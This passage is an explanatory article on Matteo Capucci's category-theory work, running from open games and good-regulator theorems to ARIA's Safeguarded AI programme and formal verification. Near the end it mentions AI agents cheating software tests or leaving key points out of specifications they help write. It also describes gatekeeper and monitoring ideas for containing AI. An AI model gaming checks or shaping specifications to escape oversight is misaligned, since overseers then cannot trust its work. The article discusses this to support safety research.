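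In both cases, the controller needs information about how the result would change, not just the result itself. The learner described earlier had a loss of 8 at p = 1, but its update used only the gradient, −8. Likewise, a player at (C,C) needs the difference between the payoffs 5 and 3.

The analogy no longer holds when several controllers act at once. The effects of small parameter changes add up. If nudging one parameter lowers the loss by 0.02 and nudging another lowers it by 0.01, nudging both lowers it by about 0.03. A gradient can therefore be split among the parameters and put back together without losing information. Payoffs don't add up this way. In the tree with payoffs of 1 and 8, switching the first decision alone changes player 1's payoff by −1 and switching the other alone changes it by 0, but switching both changes it by +7. Splitting the payoff function loses the information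 about this joint effect, and Capucci traces the distinctive difficulties of non-cooperative games to that loss.

Capucci notes that learners can also compete. Competitive gradient descent, which Schaefer and Anandkumar introduced in 2019, combines gradients in a way that loses information, as the Nashator does. It suits generative adversarial networks better than ordinary gradient descent.

There are two other, smaller differences. A payoff function covers every alternative at once, but a gradient describes only the neighbourhood of the current parameters, so a learner has to improve in steps. Gradient descent also returns a single new value, while a selection function can return several strategies or none. Capucci suggests adding a rule that picks one next strategy to try, as a counterpart to the learner's step.

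*Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022) studies statistical games, which are models of approximate inference. It describes their link with diegetic open games as important to explore.

### Limits and later work

The published construction gives every player the same type of payoff, usually a list with one number per player. Capucci admits that this "defeats the point of compositionality", since games with different numbers of players need lists of different lengths. The construction also lets all players see each other's payoffs. The slides for a talk on the paper, *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games* (Capucci, 2022), sketch a version in which each stage can have its own payoff type, but the modeller again has to supply a coplay function to translate payoffs between stages.

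A more important limit is that the theorem identifies equilibria without showing that players reach them. In the prisoner's dilemma they do so in one step, but this doesn't happen in every game. Suppose two people each get 1 if they choose the same side of a path and 0 otherwise. Both (L,L) and (R,R) are equilibria. But if the players start at (L,R) and keep responding to each other at the same time, they switch to (R,L), then back to (L,R), and never choose the same side. Capucci left two tasks for later papers, simulating play away from equilibrium and finding a general method for computing a large game's equilibria from those of its parts.

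Practical work on learning has run into the same problem. CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) describes how its team adapted equilibrium-checking software to learn strategies, for a pilot project on ticket pricing with a major airline. The team replaced the yes-or-no verdict on each strategy with a payoff and attached an optimiser to the controller's port. There are strong guarantees of convergence when one airline learns and the other's strategy is fixed, but few when both learn at once, although the team has found that the method usually works well.

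Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, relaxes the demand for exact equilibria. A choice is acceptable within ε if changing each payoff by at most ε could make it fully acceptable. At (C,C), for example, raising the payoff for C from 3 to 4 and lowering the payoff for D from 5 to 4 makes cooperation a best choice, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium within 1. Ghani proves that, for finite sets of moves, approximating two players separately and then combining them gives the same result as approximating the combined game. For games played in sequence, Ghani proves only that every approximate equilibrium of the whole comes from approximate equilibria of the parts.

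A different line of research uses category theory to compare finished games instead of assembling them from fragments. Streufert (2026) contrasts this approach with the 2021 translation in *The Category Gm for Extensive-Form Games*. In Streufert's category, the objects are whole game trees, and an arrow sends the nodes of one tree to those of another without splitting any information set. One motivation is that economists write the same game in many styles and have no formal test of whether a translation between styles is correct. Capucci and colleagues proved a theorem that settles this question for Nash equilibria. They left it open for subgame-perfect equilibria, which also require sensible play at nodes that are never reached.

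Kawamori (2026), in *Category of Strategic Games and Presheaf Corresponding to Solution Concepts*, observes that there is still no definitive category of games, and proposes one whose arrows map players to players and strategy profiles to strategy profiles. Suppose that whenever a player in the target game prefers one profile to another, the corresponding players in the source game agree. Kawamori proves that any profile the arrow maps to an equilibrium of the target game is then an equilibrium of the source game. In the pair of trees, the arrow that sends players 1 and 3 to the single player who replaces them meets this condition, so every equilibrium of the game with the merged player is also an equilibrium of the game with separate players. The converse fails because (L,L,L) is an equilibrium only when players 1 and 3 are separate.

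## From games to safety specifications for AI

By 2022 Capucci was studying where systems of any kind, not just games, settle and whether we can work that out from their parts. He did this in categorical systems theory, a general theory that the mathematician David Jaz Myers had set out in an unfinished book. Capucci's later work on AI safety uses the same theory.

### Joining systems and comparing them

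A Moore machine is a standard example of a system in this theory. It has a set of states, produces an output that depends on its current state, and moves to a new state when it receives an input. A simple thermostat is a Moore machine whose state is "on" or "off", whose output switches a heater, and whose input is a temperature reading. Every Moore machine is also a lens. The forward map turns the state into an output, and the backward map takes the state and an input and returns the next state.

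We can connect such machines, like the thermostat and a room, and we can also compare them. Suppose one model of the room tracks temperature and humidity, and a simpler model tracks only temperature. Dropping the humidity is a valid comparison if running the detailed model for one step and then dropping the humidity gives the same result as dropping it first and then running the simpler model.

A double category can represent both operations because it has two kinds of arrow. In the December 2022 slides on categorical cybernetics, Capucci uses one kind for processes that connect systems and the other for maps between their interfaces (the signals that go in and out). Squares between the arrows let him extend a comparison between parts to the larger systems that contain them.

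Comparisons can also describe behaviour. Let "fix" be a machine with a single state. Maps from fix into another machine correspond to that machine's fixed points, the states that stay the same under some constant input. For example, suppose a machine stores a number t and moves to (t + i)/2 when it receives the input i. If the input is always 10, the only fixed point is t = 10. The theory gives a rule for carrying these maps from a part to the whole.

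For some kinds of behaviour, what a whole system does differs from the combined behaviour of its parts. On his homepage, Capucci calls this emergence and says that categorical systems theory can characterise it precisely as a particular map's failure to be reversible.

### A third dimension for control

Games and learners need a controller, but a double category has no separate place for one. In the slides, Capucci adds a third kind of arrow for controllable processes, such as parametrised lenses. In the resulting triple category, a cube is a comparison of controlled systems together with their controllers.

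A Nash equilibrium is then a cube from fix into a game. It picks out a strategy profile that the players' responses leave unchanged, such as (D,D) in the diegetic prisoner's dilemma. Capucci hopes the general theory will produce the rules for computing a large game's equilibria from its parts. This needs three ingredients, but the talk presents only the first, a definition of a theory of cybernetic systems. So far, the cube restates the definition of an equilibrium but doesn't make equilibria easier to find.

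Capucci ends the slides by asking whether the framework could be used to prove theorems that hold across different kinds of systems. One of his examples is a theorem about good regulators.

### Good regulators

In 1970 Conant and Ashby claimed that any good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. The internal model principle is a related family of results in control theory. Capucci has written two papers on these ideas with Manuel Baltieri, Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo.

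*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines one system as a model of another if there is a map from the second onto the first that is consistent with how both change. For example, a two-step timer models a four-step cycle if it tracks whether the current step is odd or even.

The principle concerns a controller that has to cancel disturbances from an environment. It assumes that once the system reaches its target, the controller runs without feedback. Such a controller would have to reproduce a daily temperature cycle itself to keep cancelling it. Baltieri and colleagues prove that under this assumption the controller models the whole system, including itself. The classical result that it models the environment alone also requires the environment's state to determine everything else, an assumption they find hard to justify. They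 also point out that many real controllers keep reacting to feedback. The theorem does not cover these controllers, which include ordinary thermostats.

They then link this kind of model to Bayesian reasoning, using sets of possible states instead of probabilities. Any controller that has a model in the first sense can also be read as updating beliefs about a hidden state. These beliefs are simple because, although they change over time, they never depend on what the controller observes.

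The second paper removes the strong assumptions by changing what counts as a model. Virgo and colleagues start with a "good set" of states that an observer chooses. An agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.

Suppose a room warms by 1°C per step when the heater is on and cools by 1°C when it is off. The thermostat switches off at a reading of 24°C or more and on at 20°C or less. If it starts "on" with the room between 20 and 23°C, or "off" with the room between 21 and 24°C, the room stays between 20 and 24°C forever. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is between 20 and 23°C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24°C. When the room warms from 23 to 24°C, the thermostat switches off, and the new belief is true but less precise than the reading. The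 definition allows this because it lets an agent forget information.

Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has an interpretation of this kind, though their proof covers only deterministic systems that move in discrete steps. But the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. The theorem is this general because it requires so little of a model. Good performance therefore does not show that a system contains a detailed model an engineer could inspect. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

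### Two projects for Safeguarded AI

Capucci's recent work is part of ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The mathematician John Baez describes the programme's original idea as a mathematical box for a powerful genie (Baez, 2025, *Safeguarded AI Meeting*). The box was to be a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models of the world and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents.

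According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the theory teams were to define languages for world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. A proof certificate is an argument that a controller meets its specification in a given world model, written so that a computer can check it quickly.

Capucci leads one of the theory projects, "Doubly Categorical Systems Logic: A Theory of Specification Languages", which received over £120,000. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) describes its aim as a framework for classifying the many logics that people use to reason about complex systems, and for making them work together. He is a collaborator on the other, "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML", which is led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey and received over £500,000. That project is developing a logic whose statements have numerical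 values, for checking machine learning systems. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed both projects as active, along with 13 of the other 20 theory projects, and the remaining seven as closed.

### Certifying a whole from its parts

A paper that ARIA funded in Capucci's own line of work is Capucci and Myers (2026), *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. In assume-guarantee reasoning, an older technique that they credit to Pnueli, each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. A certificate for a component has two parts:

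- if the current state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe
- if the current state is safe, the output meets the guarantee

These match the backward and forward maps of a lens, so certified machines compose in the same way as ordinary ones.

Suppose a power supply is guaranteed to output at most 12 volts, assuming the mains voltage stays below 250 volts, and a sensor is guaranteed to stay below 60°C, assuming it receives at most 15 volts. Because 12 is less than 15, the supply's guarantee covers the sensor's assumption. The connected pair therefore needs only the assumption about the mains, and nobody has to check the combined system from scratch. If the sensor's assumption were at most 10 volts, this check would fail, even though the pair might work in practice.

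The double category provides a second rule, for comparisons. If the simple model of the room has a certificate, so does the detailed model that also tracks humidity, provided forgetting the humidity is a valid comparison. Capucci and Myers extend both rules to random systems and systems that change continuously. Engineers often use a Lyapunov function to prove that a continuous system is stable. This is a quantity that falls as the system runs, like the energy of a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. The paper gives a new way to combine such proofs, but it covers only the algebra and leaves practical tools to later work.

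### Why a specification may need degrees of truth

A common specification for a neural network is robustness, meaning that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output. Suppose the output may change by at most 0.1. For three networks, the largest changes are 0.099, 0.101 and 0.9. A yes-or-no test passes the first and fails the other two, although the second is almost as robust as the first and much more robust than the third. The test is also of little use in training, because it doesn't show whether a failing network is getting closer to passing.

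Engineers already turn specifications into numerical losses that gradient descent can reduce. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that the logical meaning of these numbers is unclear. One popular system has a proof that the loss is 0 exactly when the network meets the specification. In practice the loss never reaches 0, and the proof does not establish what a loss of 0.1 means.

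Another difficulty is how to combine statements. If "A or B" takes the larger of two scores, 4 and 3, then a small improvement to the 3 changes nothing, so training ignores B. Capucci and colleagues replace the maximum with

(aᵖ + bᵖ)^(1/p)

For scores of 4 and 3, this gives 7 when p = 1 and 5 when p = 2, and it approaches 4 as p grows. For any finite p, improving either score improves the result. The drawback is that "A or A" no longer has the same value as A. For example, when p = 1, a score of 4 becomes 8.

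Their main theorem is that the specification holds to degree e^(−L) when the loss is L, which gives every loss value a logical meaning. A loss of 0 means degree 1, a loss of 0.1 means about 0.90, and a loss of 2 means about 0.14. They call this the first quantitative result of its kind for a logic used in training.

The theorem covers only propositional specifications, which cannot contain phrases such as "for every input". The full robustness rule needs such a phrase because it applies to every input near a given one. The project's title refers to a predicate logic, which would allow such phrases, and Capucci writes on his homepage that work on it continues. The paper has no experiments, though it cites a separate study with results that its authors call very encouraging.

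### How the programme changed

In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to spend £18 million on a team to develop machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme director, said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple now expected that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would arrive without it. The programme would instead build a broader set of tools for AI systems to use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, meaning one mathematically proven to work as specified.

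The theory work changed as well. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, all but a few of the theory teams were cut off from the main project and could do whatever they wanted. This is compatible with ARIA's list, since a project can stay active outside the main effort. Capucci remained closely involved. The post names him, Myers, Sophie Libkind and Jason Brown among those due to write a 300-page account of the whole system by September 2026. One of its central parts is the approach in Libkind and Myers (2025), *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, which develops the double-category view of joining and comparing systems.

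Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Its goal is an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware designs and control systems. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to the fact that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

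### The case for category theory in AI safety

Capucci's own argument is about systems in general. On the homepage, Capucci writes that category theory can give the study of adaptive systems strong and flexible foundations, and that categorical logic can impose guarantees on their behaviour. Capucci also argues that the most interesting statements about systems are quantitative, such as how large an error is or how likely a property is to hold.

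There is no sign that Capucci has spoken at an AI alignment workshop or published a view on how dangerous AI is. Baltieri (2023), *A relational theory of agency (and goals?)*, was a talk at the Japan AI Alignment Conference, but it doesn't show what Capucci thinks. Taking part in a safety programme doesn't show this either, since people join for many reasons.

ARIA's case is more practical. Real systems mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks, and engineers have a different modelling language for each. Ammann argues that choosing one of these languages would limit what the toolkit can do. Circuits, program structures and many kinds of model are diagrams in the categorical sense, so a single foundation could support them all. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which modern databases are built on.

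Some of Capucci's colleagues have made a broader case. In 2021 the Topos Institute, a research institute for applied category theory, held a summit called *Finding the Right Abstractions* with AI safety researchers. A report from the institute says that ideas at the core of AI safety, such as agency, control and flourishing, still lack good mathematical abstractions, and that AI with general abilities is highly unlikely to lead to human flourishing without them. This claim is the closest to Capucci's work on agency, but it is also the hardest to test, and work such as verifying a firewall doesn't depend on it.

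### Objections

Most of the doubts on record come from people who work on these ideas. One is that a new language may not lead to anything new. In his 2022 slides, Capucci asks whether categorical abstractions will prove useful for studying the behaviour of machines. The same year, he shared a reading list on double categories in *Matteo Capucci*, a chat thread about his work (Capucci, 2022). Fabrizio Genovese asked there whether anyone had an established way to turn models based on double categories into efficient software, as people had done with open games. Nobody in the thread named one. His question was about double categories in general, not Capucci's use of them.

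The quantitative logic is a good reply, because its theorem about losses is a new result on a problem that engineers already had. The work on certificates is a weaker reply, because it puts several known kinds of reasoning into one framework but has not yet certified a system that other methods could not. The programme is also building software for working with categorical ideas, which may eventually answer Genovese.

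A second objection is that a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. Ammann acknowledges this about the programme as a whole, writing that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. The objection also applies to Capucci and Myers. If the mains voltage rises to 400 volts, the certificate for the power supply and sensor no longer guarantees anything. Ammann proposes monitoring systems as they run to check whether observations still fit the model. This can catch some errors, but perhaps not before they do harm.

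Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder for AI agents to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But an agent that helps write the specification could still leave out something important, and the proof would then be correct but of little use. Ammann says the programme's gains from AI still depend on how aligned and reliable the agents are.

The examples are also small. Ammann says that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and wants the programme to move beyond toy examples. This criticism applies to formal verification in general, but also to Capucci's papers, which contain theorems and illustrations rather than verified products. Ammann also points to an earlier American programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.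 That programme shows that formal verification can work at a useful scale, though not that it needs category theory. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce the effort of verification.

The hardest problem is specifying what people want. Ammann lists finding out which risks people accept and combining their conflicting preferences as an open challenge. Capucci's mathematics doesn't address this problem. In the theorem about good regulators, the observer supplies the good set, and in the work on certificates, the engineer decides which states are safe. That is reasonable for a thermostat or a firewall, where people can largely agree on what counts as success. Agreement would be much harder to reach for an AI system that makes decisions across a whole society, and people would still have to decide what to specify even if they had a better language for specifications.
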